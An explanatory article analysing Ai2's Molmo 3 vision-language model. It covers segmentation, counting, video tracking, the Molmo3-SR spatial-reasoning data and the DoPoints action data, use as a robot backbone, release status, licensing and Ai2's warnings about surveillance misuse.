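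Training data is probably just as important. People can see whether an outline fits and correct it if it doesn't, so Meta has been able to produce good masks in very large numbers for several generations of SAM. Nobody can correct a depth label by eye, so depth specialists have had to rely more on sensors, reconstructions and rendered scenes. Molmo 3 learned to draw masks as one task among many, while Meta devoted all of SAM 3 to it.

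Each developer also leads on the test it made, Ai2 on Depth-Eval and Meta on SACo/Gold. Both presumably trained on data similar to their test images. Testing SAM 3 on the masks of PixMoPoints-Eval2 would help to separate the effect of that similarity from real skill.

The scores don't show whether Molmo 3 loses points mainly on outlines or on recognition. It could get 84.0 by drawing masks as well as SAM 3 but missing the object entirely in an extra one in eleven cases, or by always finding the right object but drawing looser edges. The difference matters because a robot can usually cope with a loose edge around the right mug, but not with a mask around the wrong one.

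SAM 3's lead may not carry over to complicated requests. On Ai2's video tracking benchmark, where people wrote descriptions of the objects to follow, SAM 3 scored 36.3, Molmo 2 scored 56.2, and MolmoPoint scored 62.5. Both Molmo models used SAM 2 to turn their points into masks, so their advantage came from working out which objects the description meant. For a request like "the player who passes the ball", a VLM that picks the player and a specialist that draws the outline may still work better together than either alone.

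### Counting by pointing

Molmo models count by pointing at things one at a time, so the accuracy of a count depends on the points. In the example with ten mugs, the model would answer nine. If it had placed another stray point, it would have answered ten, which is the correct total even though some of the points would be wrong.

Small error rates add up in crowded pictures. If a model has a 95% chance of finding each object, independently of the others, and never places a stray point, it counts four mugs correctly 81% of the time but thirty sheep only 21% of the time.

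The published comparisons in Local Model Watch and 智东西 include no separate score for Molmo 3's counting. The nearest guide is MolmoPoint, which scored 74.5 on the counting part of Point-Bench, against 71.4 for Molmo 2 and 95.6 for people. Clark and colleagues observed that MolmoPoint was better than Molmo 2 at finding small objects but was sometimes off by one when there were many similar objects. In one example it found a partly hidden saddle that Molmo 2 missed, and in another it overlooked a plate.

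### Pointing and tracking in video

The same tokens work for video. Each image vector belongs to one frame, so selecting a vector also selects a moment, and the model doesn't have to write a time stamp. Pointing is less precise in video than in photos because each frame gets only one crop. If Molmo 3 shrinks frames to 378 pixels across, as Molmo 2 does, a cell spans about 24 pixels of a video 1,920 pixels wide. This is precise enough to mark a footballer but may not be for the ball.

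The new method helped much less with counting in video than with pointing in images. On Ai2's test, Molmo 2 gave the exact count 35.5% of the time, MolmoPoint 35.6%, and a version specialised for video 36.0%. The specialised version gained more when near-correct counts were accepted, scoring 58.7% against 53.3% for Molmo 2. This measure allows an error of 1 plus 5% of the true number, rounded down.

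The evidence on pointing in video is conflicting. MolmoPoint had a lower F1 than Molmo 2 (36.2 against 38.4), but when people compared the two models' answers to 470 requests, they preferred MolmoPoint 188 times and Molmo 2 130 times, with 152 ties. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The results may conflict because people accept some reasonable answers that don't match the reference masks, such as a point on the right object at a slightly different moment.

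Tracking improved more clearly, and Clark and colleagues tested why. In shorter training runs, replacing the new tokens with text coordinates lowered the tracking F1 from 59.3 to 54.7. Removing their new tracking data as well lowered it to 53.8. That data combines human-made tracks of many kinds of objects with computer-generated scenes in which things often pass behind each other. Removing it made little difference overall, but F1 fell from 37.9 to 30.3 for videos outside the main categories of animals, people, sports and dancers.

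Pointing in video already has practical uses. Ai2 describes an agent from Harvard and the Broad Institute that uses Molmo, without retraining, to track animals in recordings of experiments. A laboratory that wants to move such a system to Molmo 3 should first compare the two models on its own footage. The press accounts don't give tracking scores for Molmo 3, and the drop in performance that Ai2 reports on long videos could matter for recordings that last hours.

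## Answering questions about space

Molmo 3 answers questions about space in words. A user might ask whether a lamp is nearer to the sofa or the armchair, whether a person on the sofa could see the television, or what would be on their left as they came through the door. Ai2 made a dataset called Molmo3-SR (SR presumably stands for spatial reasoning) to teach this skill.

### From depths to relations

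The simplest spatial questions are about which of two things is nearer to the camera. Answering one requires estimating two depths and comparing them. An error in overall scale doesn't change the answer, because the three cats stay in the same order if the model puts them all 20% too far away. Separate errors for each cat can change the order. If the black-and-white cat is at 3.2 metres and the orange one at 3.5, and each estimate is typically off by 10% independently, the model gets the order right only about three times in four.

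Other questions require a change of viewpoint. For example, a photo might show a door at (−1, 4), a sofa at (0.5, 2) and a lamp at (2, 4), where the coordinates give each object's position on the floor in metres to the right of the camera and metres in front of it. If a person comes in through the door and faces the sofa, is the lamp on their left or their right?

The person looks in the direction g = (1.5, −2), from the door to the sofa. The lamp lies in the direction v = (3, 0) from the door. The side depends on the sign of

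s = g₂v₁ − g₁v₂ = (−2 × 3) − (1.5 × 0) = −6

A positive number means right and a negative one means left, so the lamp is on the person's left. In the photo, the lamp is to the right of both the door and the sofa. A model that judges left and right from the photo will get this wrong, however well it estimates depth.

A precise depth estimate hardly helps here, because any estimate of the lamp's depth between 3.2 and 5 metres gives the same answer. Depth-Eval, Ai2's depth benchmark, accepts exactly that range, so a high score on it doesn't guarantee good answers to spatial questions.

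Whether someone can see an object from a given place depends on what is in between. Suppose a person on the sofa has their eyes 1.2 metres above the floor, and the middle of the television is at 1 metre. Halfway between them, the line of sight is 1.1 metres above the floor. A coffee table there would not block the view, but a tall bookcase would. The television may be fully visible to the camera in either case.

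*SAT*, a paper on training models in spatial skills, separates questions about fixed positions from dynamic ones, such as how a scene would look from another viewpoint or how the observer moved. It argues that earlier studies tested only the fixed kind, although models need to handle the dynamic kind in the real world.

A user could also ask Molmo 3 for the points, their depths and the field of view, then use the formula in a short program to calculate the lamp answer. Comparing the program's answers with the model's direct answers would show whether the model's mistakes come from misjudging positions or from reasoning about them.

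### How Ai2 made the questions

According to 智东西, Ai2 built Molmo3-SR by first using software to calculate facts such as distances and visibility from a 3D scene. A language model then phrases a question, and the answer comes from the scene's geometry.

For the living room, the software might calculate that the lamp is 2.5 metres from the sofa and the armchair is 1.4 metres away. The language model could use these distances to write the question "Which is closer to the sofa, the lamp or the armchair?" The answer, "the armchair", comes from the distances, so the language model doesn't have to judge the scene.

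This avoids the weakness of Molmo 2's caption-based video questions, where a mistake in a caption could end up in the answer. Having a general VLM answer spatial questions from the images would have been even riskier. Qwen3.8-27B averages only 55.1 on Ai2's spatial tests, so a model at that level would probably give many wrong answers, and Molmo 3 would learn from them.

Once the software exists, making more questions also takes little extra work. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs, each with a distance to ask about. *SAT*, which generated its questions with a physics simulator, makes the same point about its own data. However, a model probably learns less from the hundredth question about one room than from the first question about a new room.

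### What can still go wrong

The quality of the 3D scene limits the accuracy of the answer. If a scan has a hole where a window should be, the software will count too few windows. A simulated scene has no such holes, but it may look less like a real room.

Wording is a less obvious source of error, since a correct calculation can be paired with a question that means something else. For example, if a lamp is 10 centimetres from one end of a 2.2-metre-long sofa and a coffee table is 30 centimetres in front of it, most people would say the lamp is closer to the sofa. But if the software measures between the centres of objects, the lamp could easily be 1.35 metres from the sofa and the table 1.05 metres, so the answer would be labelled "the table".

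"Left of the sofa" is ambiguous too. If the sofa faces the camera, the left side for someone sitting on it is on the right of the picture. The software has to follow one convention, and the question has to make clear which one. A language model asked to write natural questions might well drop a phrase like "from the camera's point of view" because it sounds clumsy, which would make the answer less certain.

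Fixed templates keep such phrases but produce stilted language. One question in *VSI 33K*, another spatial dataset, is "In this room, how many window(s) can be found?" A model trained on thousands of questions like that may do worse when a user asks, "Are there enough windows in here for all my plants?" This is presumably why Ai2 had a language model do the writing.

Some questions have a correct answer that the images don't show. For example, the scene data may include a second armchair that appears in no photo. A model trained to answer "two" when asked to count the armchairs learns to guess from what living rooms usually contain. Software can prevent this by using only objects visible in the chosen images, though it then needs a rule for partly visible objects, such as an armchair with one leg in view. It also needs a rule for near ties, because if two objects are 3.0 and 3.1 metres away,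 skipping the question is safer than expecting the model to judge which is closer.

智东西 doesn't describe Ai2's rules for these cases. Reading a few hundred questions next to their images would be a good way to check them once the dataset is available.

### Several questions for each set of images

Molmo3-SR has 6.02 million question-answer pairs. Many of them concern the same images, so Ai2 merged them into 2.6 million training examples, with an average of about 2.3 pairs each. The model encodes the images in an example once and uses the result for all its questions. Compared with encoding them again for every question, this saves

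1 − 2.6 / 6.02 = 57%

of the image encodings.

Sharing images between questions saves nearly as much work in the language model, because images take up far more of its input than short questions do. Eight images at one crop each come to almost 1,600 vectors, if Molmo 3 uses as many per crop as Molmo 2. If a question and its answer take 50 tokens, one question by itself needs about 1,650 positions in the sequence, while 2.3 questions that share the images need about 1,715, or roughly 745 each.

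Merging questions into one example could cause a problem if the model could see earlier answers when answering later questions. Suppose the first answer is "The lamp is 2.5 metres from the sofa" and the second is "The armchair is 1.4 metres from the sofa." If the third question asks which of the two is closer to the sofa, the model could compare the numbers and ignore the images. Molmo 2's message trees prevent this, and Molmo 3 very likely uses them too.

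Ai2 also tested whether merging affects what the model learns. According to 智东西, after 1,000 training steps the version with merged questions averaged 58.3 on seven spatial tests, compared with 56.0 for the version with one question per example.

Both versions trained for the same number of steps, but the merged version probably trained on more questions. If each step used the same number of examples in both versions, it trained on 2.3 times as many. Its 2.3-point gain may come entirely from those extra questions (the match between the two figures is a coincidence). A fairer test of merging would train the other version for about 2,300 steps. If that version also reached 58.3, merging would not improve learning from each question, but it would still serve Ai2's purposes by reaching the same score with less than half the image processing.

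Molmo3-SR's 2.6 million examples make up about 12% of the pool for the second training stage, if Ai2 counts them in merged form. In that case, the percentage understates the dataset's weight in training, because each example contains more than two questions on average.

### The seven spatial tests

At the end of training, Molmo 3 4B averages 64.5 on seven spatial reasoning benchmarks, according to Local Model Watch, compared with 55.1 for Qwen3.8-27B, which has about six times as many parameters. Neither Local Model Watch nor 智东西 names the seven tests or gives an average for the 8B model. But the 8B model beats Qwen3.8-27B in all 13 areas of Ai2's overall comparison, so it probably has a higher spatial reasoning average too.

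The seven tests in the experiment with merged questions are presumably the same. If so, both versions had already outscored Qwen3.8-27B after 1,000 steps, and the rest of the training added only about six points to the better version's score. This quick gain suggests that part of the lead comes from learning how to interpret such questions, such as whose left is meant. That skill is useful, but a general model might pick up some of it from a clearer prompt.

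What the averages mean depends on the format of the tests. Many spatial benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model scores points by guessing. If c is the score from guessing and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, then the share of answers it knows is

k = (score − c) / (100 − c)

| Format of all seven tests | Score from guessing | Molmo 3 4B knows | Qwen3.8-27B knows |
|---|---|---|---|
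| Open answers | 0 | 64.5% | 55.1% |
| Four options | 25 | 53% | 40% |
| Two options | 50 | 29% | 10% |

If each question had two options, Molmo 3 would work out almost three times as many answers as Qwen3.8-27B. If the questions were open-ended, it would work out only about a sixth more. The real tests may well mix these formats. In all of these cases, the 4B model fails to work out at least a third of the answers, so it is not yet reliable enough for a robot that has to act on every answer.

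Molmo 3 could also be behind on some of the tests in an average. For example, if it led Qwen3.8-27B by 18 points on four tests and trailed it by 2 points on the other three, it would still be 9.4 points ahead overall. らぼまる quotes Ai2 as claiming a lead over general-purpose open-weight models "on average" in spatial and embodied question answering, which doesn't rule out lower scores on individual tests. Embodied questions are about acting in a scene, such as which drawer a robot should open to find a spoon.

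The claim covers only open models, whereas Ai2's claims about depth and surface direction also cover closed ones. Ai2's claim about pointing in flat images is also limited to open models, and Gemini 4 Argon beats the 8B model at that task. At least one closed model therefore probably has a higher average on spatial questions. GPT-6 Astra beats Molmo 3 8B in two of the 13 areas, and answering spatial questions could easily be one of them.

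Closed models would plausibly do better here than on depth, because a large general model can reason through the lamp question step by step in writing, even with only a rough idea of where things are. The calculation still gives the right answer when depths are off by up to a quarter. Molmo 3's advantage is in measurement, so it should be greater on questions that need an accurate distance than on those that mostly require reasoning.

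### Molmo2-ER, the earlier specialist

Ai2 had already trained a model for such questions: Molmo2-ER, a VLM specialised in spatial and embodied reasoning. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a May paper on robot control, introduced it as the base for its robot model.

Ai2 trained Molmo2-ER partly on existing datasets. Ai2's *Molmo2-ER · array/SAT* contains 175,000 two-choice questions from *SAT* about indoor scenes from ProcTHOR, a program that generates simulated houses. Ai2's *Molmo2-ER · ellisbrown/SIMS-VSI* adds 203,000 question-answer pairs about videos recorded by a simulated agent moving through such houses.

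The simulator has the exact position of every wall and chair, so these answers don't contain errors caused by gaps in a scan. But the scenes are all indoors and computer-generated, so a model trained on them may not do as well with a photo of a cluttered garage or a street market.

*SAT* would also suit the merging that Ai2 used for Molmo 3. The full dataset has 218,000 questions about 22,000 scenes, or about ten per scene. If all of a scene's questions used the same images, merging them would cut the number of image encodings by about 90%.

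The comparison with Qwen3.8-27B doesn't show whether Molmo 3 answers spatial questions better than Molmo2-ER, because Ai2's claim covers general-purpose models and Molmo2-ER is a specialist. Molmo 3 and Molmo2-ER both come in a 4B version, so running them on the same seven tests would be a fair comparison. If Molmo2-ER scored higher, spreading Molmo 3's training over depth, masks, video and other tasks would seem to have weakened its spatial answers. A higher score for Molmo 3 would probably be due to its training in geometry, though Molmo3-SR could also be responsible.

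Anyone who wants to train their own model can already download a collection of the older Molmo2-ER datasets from Ai2. Ai2 had no such collection for Molmo 3 on the day of its release.

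## Showing where and how to act, and serving as a base for robots

Opening a drawer requires knowing where it is, which part to hold, and which way to move it. Molmo 3 can mark the part to hold and the direction of movement on a picture, and Ai2 made a dataset called DoPoints to teach it this. In 智东西's example of cleaning a toilet, the labels show where to grip the brush and which way to scrub.

The direction matters because similar-looking parts can need different movements. The handles of a hinged cupboard door and a sliding one may look the same, but a robot has to pull the first forward and move the second sideways. A model that only points would put a dot on either handle without showing which way to move it.

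### What an arrow leaves open

A flat arrow on a picture can stand for more than one movement in space. The camera in the depth examples has a focal length of 866 pixels. A drawer handle at (0.4, 0.5, 2), measured in metres to the right, down and away from the camera, appears 173 pixels to the right of the picture's centre and 217 below it. If someone pulls the drawer out 30 centimetres, the handle moves to (0.4, 0.5, 1.7) and appears 204 pixels to the right and 255 below. The arrow between the two positions in the picture points down and to the right. A knob that slid 11 centimetres down and to the right from the same starting point, without coming any closer, would produce the same arrow.

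The surface normal can help here, since a drawer usually moves along the normal of its front. Local Model Watch doesn't specify whether Molmo 3 outputs 2D or 3D directions. 3D directions would be much more useful for a robot.

### How people and a model made DoPoints

A model first wrote the steps of each task. Then 552 people marked the places and movements, producing about 141,000 points, or roughly 255 per person. This division of work seems sensible because language models are trained on plenty of written instructions for household jobs and can easily list the steps, but finding the right spot on a particular brush takes someone who can see it.

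DoPoints makes up at most about 0.6% of the data pool for the second training stage, even counting every point as a separate example. Ai2 may sample it more often than its share of the pool, as it did with video pointing in Molmo 2.

Many steps have more than one right answer. A person can hold a brush anywhere along the upper part of its handle. Scrubbing goes back and forth, so two opposite arrows can both be correct, but a test that accepted only one annotator's arrow would treat the other as 180 degrees wrong. The annotators also worked from pictures, where it can be hard to tell a lid that screws off from one that pulls off.

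### Human labels against model labels

Ai2 fine-tuned one version of the model on the human labels and another on labels generated by a model. 智东西 reports that, on pictures of tasks, the version trained on human labels scored 74.0 for the direction of the action, and the other scored 50.5.

The human labels are far better than the model-made ones under any likely scoring rule, but how bad 50.5 is depends on the rule. If a direction counts as right when it is within 90 degrees of the reference, random arrows would score 50, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the model-made labels. If the limit is 45 degrees on a flat picture, random arrows would score 25. In that case, the correction for guessing used for the spatial tests implies that the model gets 34% of directions right without guessing when trained on model-made labels, and 65% when trained on human ones.

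Ai2 has used synthetic data successfully elsewhere, for spatial questions and for the artificial screenshots behind MolmoPoint, where software could supply the correct answers. But software can't supply the correct way to scrub a toilet, so the labelling model has to judge it from the picture, and the model trained on its labels learns its mistakes. Making ten times as many labels would not help much if the mistakes are consistent, for example if the labelling model tends to draw arrows towards an object instead of along its path.

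The 23.5-point gap may still overstate the advantage. If people also labelled the test pictures, the first version benefited from learning their habits. For instance, an annotator can show how to unscrew a lid by drawing an arrow along the near edge or the far edge, and the two arrows point in opposite directions for the same turn. Having a robot follow each model's instructions would be a better test, because it would show whether the lid comes off.

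The result also covers only directions. General models are now good at pointing, so the labels they make for places might be nearly good enough. Human labels of this kind also take fairly little time to make. At half a minute per point, labeling all of DoPoints would take about 1,200 hours, or a little over two hours per annotator.

### From a mark to a movement

The model card says that Molmo 3 does not directly predict robot actions. It can show where a hand should grip the brush, but it does not output the arm's joint movements. According to Local Model Watch, the card suggests building on the model by using it as a tool within a larger system or fine-tuning it for related tasks.

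As a tool, Molmo 3 would supply the mark and ordinary robot software would do the rest. The software first combines the pixel with a depth to get a position relative to the camera. It then converts this to a position relative to the robot's base:

p_robot = R × p_camera + t

R describes how the camera is turned relative to the base, and t is the camera's position. A planner then computes how to move the gripper there without hitting anything, and a controller drives the motors.

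Most of the risk in the first step comes from the depth estimate, which can pass Ai2's depth benchmark and still send the gripper past the handle. A careful builder would use the model to choose the point and a depth sensor to measure its distance.

A single direction also describes only the start of a curved movement. Suppose a door handle is 80 centimetres from the hinge. The handle first moves at right angles to the door. A gripper that keeps going in that direction is 6 millimetres off the handle's path after 10 centimetres and more than 9 centimetres off after 40, by which point it will have lost its grip or strained the hinge. The robot has to correct its course as it pulls, using new pictures or the force it measures at its wrist.

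Ai2 has a separate model that forecasts whole paths. In *MolmoMotion* (June 2026), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues describe how it takes a written instruction and predicts how points will move in 3D. They argue for using world coordinates, which are fixed to the scene. If the camera is on a robot's wrist, a stationary cup seems to move whenever the arm does, but its world coordinates stay the same.

Directions and paths don't show how hard to press, so a robot could follow the marks for the toilet brush perfectly but press too lightly to clean the toilet.

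### What turns a VLM into a robot controller

The alternative is to train the VLM itself to move the robot. The VLM then serves as the backbone of a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns images and an instruction into movements. Developers have to add training data from robots and a way to output movements, and they often add an input for the arm's current position.

The data usually comes from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the pictures, the instruction and every movement, and the model learns to predict the next movement from what came before. Demonstrations are slow to collect, which is the main reason for starting from a VLM. If the backbone can already find a red mug from its description, the model mostly has to learn from the demonstrations how to reach and grip.

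A robot arm with a gripper is often controlled with seven numbers per time step. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give its rotation, and one opens or closes the gripper. The simplest way to get these numbers from a language model is to divide each one's range into, say, 256 intervals and represent each interval with a token. If the hand can move at most 5 centimetres either way per step, each interval is about 0.4 millimetres wide, which is precise enough for most jobs. But at ten steps per second, the model must produce 70 tokens per second, so developers often compress a series of movements into fewer tokens.

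Another common method adds a separate output part that produces the numbers directly. In one version, called flow matching, it starts from a random movement a and improves it in small steps:

a ← a + Δ × v(a, τ, c)

Here c is the information from the VLM, τ is the progress so far from 0 to 1, Δ is the step size, and v is a trained network that gives the direction of the correction. With Δ = 0.1, ten corrections complete the movement. The random start is useful when a task can be done well in several ways. If half of the demonstrators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, a model trained to predict the average would steer the robot into the vase. With flow matching, some random starts lead left and others right.

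In a design like this, the robot may never use the VLM's written answers. The added part uses the VLM's internal vectors, so Molmo 3's ability to judge depth helps only if those vectors encode depth in a form the added part can use. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations can also damage this ability through catastrophic forgetting.

### The 4B model as a backbone

Ai2 tested Molmo 3 4B in this role. Faisal reports that it matched Qwen models of similar size on standard robot-manipulation benchmarks and beat them on tasks that require spatial reasoning. He gives no scores and doesn't name the benchmarks, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

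Molmo 3 4B scores more than twice as high as the much larger Qwen3.8-27B on Ai2's depth test, but its strength in judging depth did not give it a lead on the standard robot benchmarks. One possible reason is that many manipulation benchmarks use the same camera position and similar objects in training and testing. A model can then learn from the demonstrations alone how far to reach for a cup at a certain place in the picture, without learning to judge distances in general. This shortcut fails when the task changes more or the instruction refers to "the bowl behind the box", so a better sense of space should help in those cases. The gains on spatial tasks fit this explanation.

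Small differences between robot models are also hard to detect. If two models each have a true success rate of about 80%, their scores over 100 attempts can easily differ by 10 points by chance. With 500 attempts each, chance differences of up to 5 points are still common. Either model could therefore be modestly better even when their results are described as "matched".

The most useful comparison would be with Molmo2-ER, which Ai2 already uses as a backbone. If Molmo 3 did no better with the same demonstrations, there would be little reason to replace Molmo2-ER in a robot, however much better Molmo 3 is at estimating depth.

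### MolmoAct and MolmoAct 2

Ai2's own robot models show one way to use spatial skills. Ai2 released the first MolmoAct in August 2025 and called it an action reasoning model. The institute argued that language models mostly reason in text, which is poorly suited to movement, much as people struggle to learn a dance move by reading about it.

MolmoAct, which builds on the first Molmo, works in stages. It first produces tokens that describe the depth of the scene, then a series of waypoints on the image for the hand to follow, and finally the commands for the robot. The waypoints form a line that a person can check before the arm moves and redraw if, for example, it goes through a glass. The developers found this more reliable than correcting the robot in words. This makes sense, since an instruction like "a bit more to the left" doesn't specify how far to move or whose left is meant.

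These stages take time. If a model generated 100 tokens per second and produced 100 tokens of reasoning before each movement, the arm would stand still for a second each time. The *MolmoAct2* paper lists this delay among the obstacles to practical use. It also lists the closed nature of the leading models, the expensive hardware that open-weight models need, and success rates after fine-tuning that are too low to depend on.

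For MolmoAct 2, released in May 2026, Ai2 changed the backbone to Molmo2-ER, which it had trained on 3.3 million samples. The name of the training recipe, "specialize-then-rehearse", suggests that Ai2 trained the model on the new skills first and then on the old ones again.

The release includes data for a two-armed robot and for the SO-100 and SO-101, inexpensive arms popular with hobbyists. According to Ai2's *MolmoAct 2* (2026), people downloaded its files more than 400,000 times in the first few weeks. At the end of May, Ai2 added the full code and training data, including fine-tuning scripts and recordings of all its evaluation runs. It also made the model available through LeRobot, Hugging Face's platform for robot learning.

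The recordings are unusually helpful because they can show whether a robot failed by reaching for the wrong cup or by dropping the right one, which a success rate doesn't show. A backbone with better spatial skills could prevent the first kind of failure but would do little about the second.

Because MolmoAct 2 outputs movements, it depends on the robot it was trained with, and an arm with different joints or a different gripper needs new demonstrations. A point that Molmo 3 marks on the handle of a brush is valid for any robot, and for a person wearing augmented-reality glasses. A laboratory with one of the supported arms would probably do best to start with MolmoAct 2, while someone with an unusual robot and working motion-planning software may do better with Molmo 3's points.

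### Video models as another base

Robot models can also use backbones other than VLMs. *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), from Black Forest Labs, a company best known for image generators, presents an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, built on a model of video, images and audio. The company calls it a world-action model because it predicts both the robot's next action and the resulting state of the scene.

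The case for this approach is that videos show how things move. A model that can predict the next frames of someone opening a door has to represent in some form how the handle moves, whereas a photo with a depth label contains no movement. Videos are also far more plentiful than robot demonstrations. When it came out in September 2026, FLUX 3 Action had the highest success rate on the RoboLab-120 leaderboard. Black Forest Labs says the model has less than half the parameters of the previous best open model and runs up to 3.95 times as fast.

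Molmo 3 also trained on video, but it learned to describe it, answer questions about it and locate things in it, rather than to predict what comes next. It should be better at following complicated instructions and measuring distances, while FLUX 3 Action may be better at modeling what happens after contact, such as when a drawer sticks or a cloth folds. Faisal mentions only Qwen models as rivals in Ai2's backbone tests. Testing a VLA built on Molmo 3 4B on RoboLab-120 would give a first comparison of the two kinds of base, although differences in the demonstrations could explain part of any gap.

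## What was opened, and on what terms

Anyone can download Molmo 3, retrain it and build on it without asking Ai2. Checking how Ai2 made it was harder at first, because a day after the release Ai2 had yet to publish the training code and at least some of the new data.

### What was available in the first two days

On December 3, Wiggers announced "open weights, data, and code" and linked to Ai2's Molmo3 collection under the label "Models and data", but the collection contained no data that day. Local Model Watch wrote on December 4 that the training data and training code were out too, but its article summarises Ai2's own documents and may only repeat the announcement. 智东西 reported the same day that the training code was still to come on GitHub, and Faisal reported that Ai2 listed some code and datasets as forthcoming. These last two accounts are probably right because they are more specific.

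| Item | State on December 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Weights of both models | Available |
| Code for running the models | Available, including a version for vLLM, a program for serving models to many users |
| Training code | Still to come |
| Eleven new datasets, including DepthPoints, NormPoints, MultiViewPoints, DoPoints and Molmo3-SR | None in the collection on December 3, some still "forthcoming" on December 4 |
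| Eleven new benchmarks | None in the collection on December 3 |
| Technical report | Linked from the announcement |
| Demo and interactive explainer | Linked from the announcement; the demo link opens the 8B model |

The gap may be short. Ai2 already had a data collection online for MolmoWeb 2, which came out a day earlier, and it completed the code and data for MolmoAct 2 within the month of that model's release. Much of the older training material is also available, in Ai2's public collections for Molmo 2 and MolmoPoint. If Ai2 reused all of Molmo 2's data, outsiders could already examine around 40% of the pool for Molmo 3's second training stage.

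The benchmarks are the missing pieces most urgently needed to judge Ai2's claims. With Normal-Eval, for example, another team could test both Molmo 3 and GPT-6 Astra and check the doubtful published scores for surface direction. Searching for overlap between training and test images requires both the benchmarks and the training data.

Even the complete datasets may not be enough to repeat some of Ai2's experiments. For example, if Ai2 publishes only the labels that passed its filter, anyone repeating its test of that filter will also need the filtering code and the original sources to recreate the rejected labels. If a source's terms forbid redistribution, Ai2 may be able to publish only the labels, and users will have to collect the images themselves.

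### Running the models

Ai2 recommends a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory for the 4B model and 24 for the 8B. Gaming PC cards are available with either amount, so a student could run either model at home. According to 智东西, long videos and sets of images need more memory.

The parameters take up about 18 gigabytes in the 8B model and 9 to 10 in the 4B, which leaves roughly 6 gigabytes free on the recommended card in both cases. The model needs this space for its input. For each token, it stores two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of the language model's 36 layers, at two bytes per number:

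2 × 1,024 × 36 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

This is about 0.15 megabytes per token for both sizes of Qwen3. A large photo, at 1,800 tokens, takes about 0.27 gigabytes. A video of 128 frames, at 100 tokens each, takes 1.9 gigabytes, and one of 384 frames takes 5.7 gigabytes, nearly all of the free space. The calculations also need memory, so the longer video probably wouldn't fit.

Local Model Watch says that users load the models through Transformers, a widely used software library, with a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which allows Python files from the model's download page to run on the user's computer. The weights are in a format that can't contain programs, so these Python files are the part to read before running Molmo 3 on a machine with sensitive data. The setting should become unnecessary once Molmo 3 is added to Transformers, which Ai2 says is in progress.

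### The licence

Ai2 released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard licence for open-source software. It lets people use, change and sell the work, including as part of a closed product. Anyone who passes the work on has to include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also grants rights to any of the contributors' patents that the work depends on, but a user who sues someone for patent infringement over the work loses those rights. The work comes with no warranty, and the licence doesn't limit what people may use it for.

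The model card sounds more restrictive. In it, Ai2 says Molmo 3 is intended for research and education and asks users to follow its Responsible Use Guidelines. Ai2's card for an earlier web agent, *MolmoWeb 8B*, combines the Apache licence with the same request, so this seems to be Ai2's usual wording. A statement of intended use is probably not a condition of the licence. If that's right, a company may sell a product based on Molmo 3, though Ai2 doesn't present the model as ready for one.

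The training data could be a bigger problem for such a company. In the model card for MolmoPoint 8B, Ai2 warns that some of the third-party training datasets allow only academic and non-commercial research, and tells users to check whether the model suits their purpose. Molmo 3 uses much of the same data, and draws on more than 30 sources for its new geometric labels, so some of its data very likely has similar restrictions.

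The law is unsettled on whether such terms affect someone who uses only the finished model and never copies the dataset. A university lab can mostly ignore this question, but a company that wants to put Molmo 3 in a warehouse robot should first get legal advice and a list of the data sources.

### The parts Ai2 inherited

Even if Ai2 published all of its own data, most of the data behind Molmo 3 would remain private, because the model builds on Qwen3 and SigLIP 2. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens of text, and Google trained SigLIP 2 on WebLI, its internal collection of some 10 billion images with text from the web. Both companies released the weights under Apache 2.0 but not the training data.

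If each of the 22.32 million examples in Molmo 3's second training stage had 10,000 tokens, a generous estimate, they would total 223 billion tokens, or 0.6% of Qwen3's training text.

This makes some mistakes hard to trace. If Molmo 3 kept confusing two kinds of surgical clamp, a researcher could search Ai2's data and find that every clamp is labeled correctly, or that there are no clamps at all. The confusion could then come from captions in WebLI or text in Qwen3's training data, which the researcher couldn't search. Mistakes in the new spatial skills should be easier to trace, because Ai2 taught most of those skills with its own data.

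Molmo 2-O, the version of Molmo 2 built on Ai2's own Olmo, avoids part of this. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) promises "full traceability back to training data" for the language model. However, if Molmo 2-O uses the SigLIP 2 encoder, as the 8B version does, researchers can inspect the encoder's weights but not its training images.

Ai2's overview page, *Molmo*, describes the Qwen-based 8B version of Molmo 2 as the strongest overall for video understanding, which may be why Ai2 built Molmo 3 on Qwen3 too. Once Ai2 releases the training code and data, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training on Olmo. That would restore much of the lost traceability and show how much of Molmo 3's skill depends on Qwen3.

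### Uses Ai2 rules out

The cards exclude coding, tool use, operating a computer and directly controlling a robot. Tool use here means the model itself calling other programs, such as a search engine or a calculator. Another system can still call Molmo 3 as a tool.

These exclusions describe what the model is suited to, and the licence doesn't enforce them. Qwen3 can write code, so Molmo 3 may too, but Ai2 did not train it for that, and further training can erode existing skills. Qwen3 also handles more than a hundred languages, so Molmo 3 might well understand a request in Spanish for the nearest chair, but Ai2 supports only English. Someone who needs Spanish could have another model translate the requests, or test a few hundred of them in both languages and compare the points Molmo 3 returns.

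### Surveillance and weapons

According to Local Model Watch, Ai2 warns in the card that a model that can detect and track people and objects could help with surveillance without consent or with choosing targets for weapons. Ai2 also says that it can't monitor how people use the weights after release, and that whoever deploys the model has to provide safeguards and testing. The download doesn't require registration, so Ai2 may not know who has the model.

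A company that offers a model only through its own servers has more control over its use and can, for example, block an account that uploads hours of street footage. Someone who runs Molmo 3 on their own graphics card pays for little more than electricity, and nobody else has access to the footage or the questions. The model's small size makes it practical for analyzing such footage privately, as well as useful to students.

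### The case for openness and the case for withholding

Ai2 argues that openness makes AI more accountable. In its announcement of the week's releases, it gives examples of what outsiders learned from its open material. Besides the hidden behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, they found where a model's reasoning abilities came from and how much models reuse text that people wrote.

The last two examples make the strongest case for publishing data, because finding reused text in a model's output requires training data to compare it with. But several of the examples concern Olmo, whose training data is open from the beginning. The same study of Molmo 3 couldn't check Qwen3's training text, which is private. The argument therefore supports Olmo better than it supports Molmo 3, though Molmo 3 should still be much easier to study than Gemini 4 Argon.

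Open data lets outsiders hold Ai2 accountable for how it built a model, but it doesn't help hold users accountable for what they do with the model. A closed service has the advantage there.

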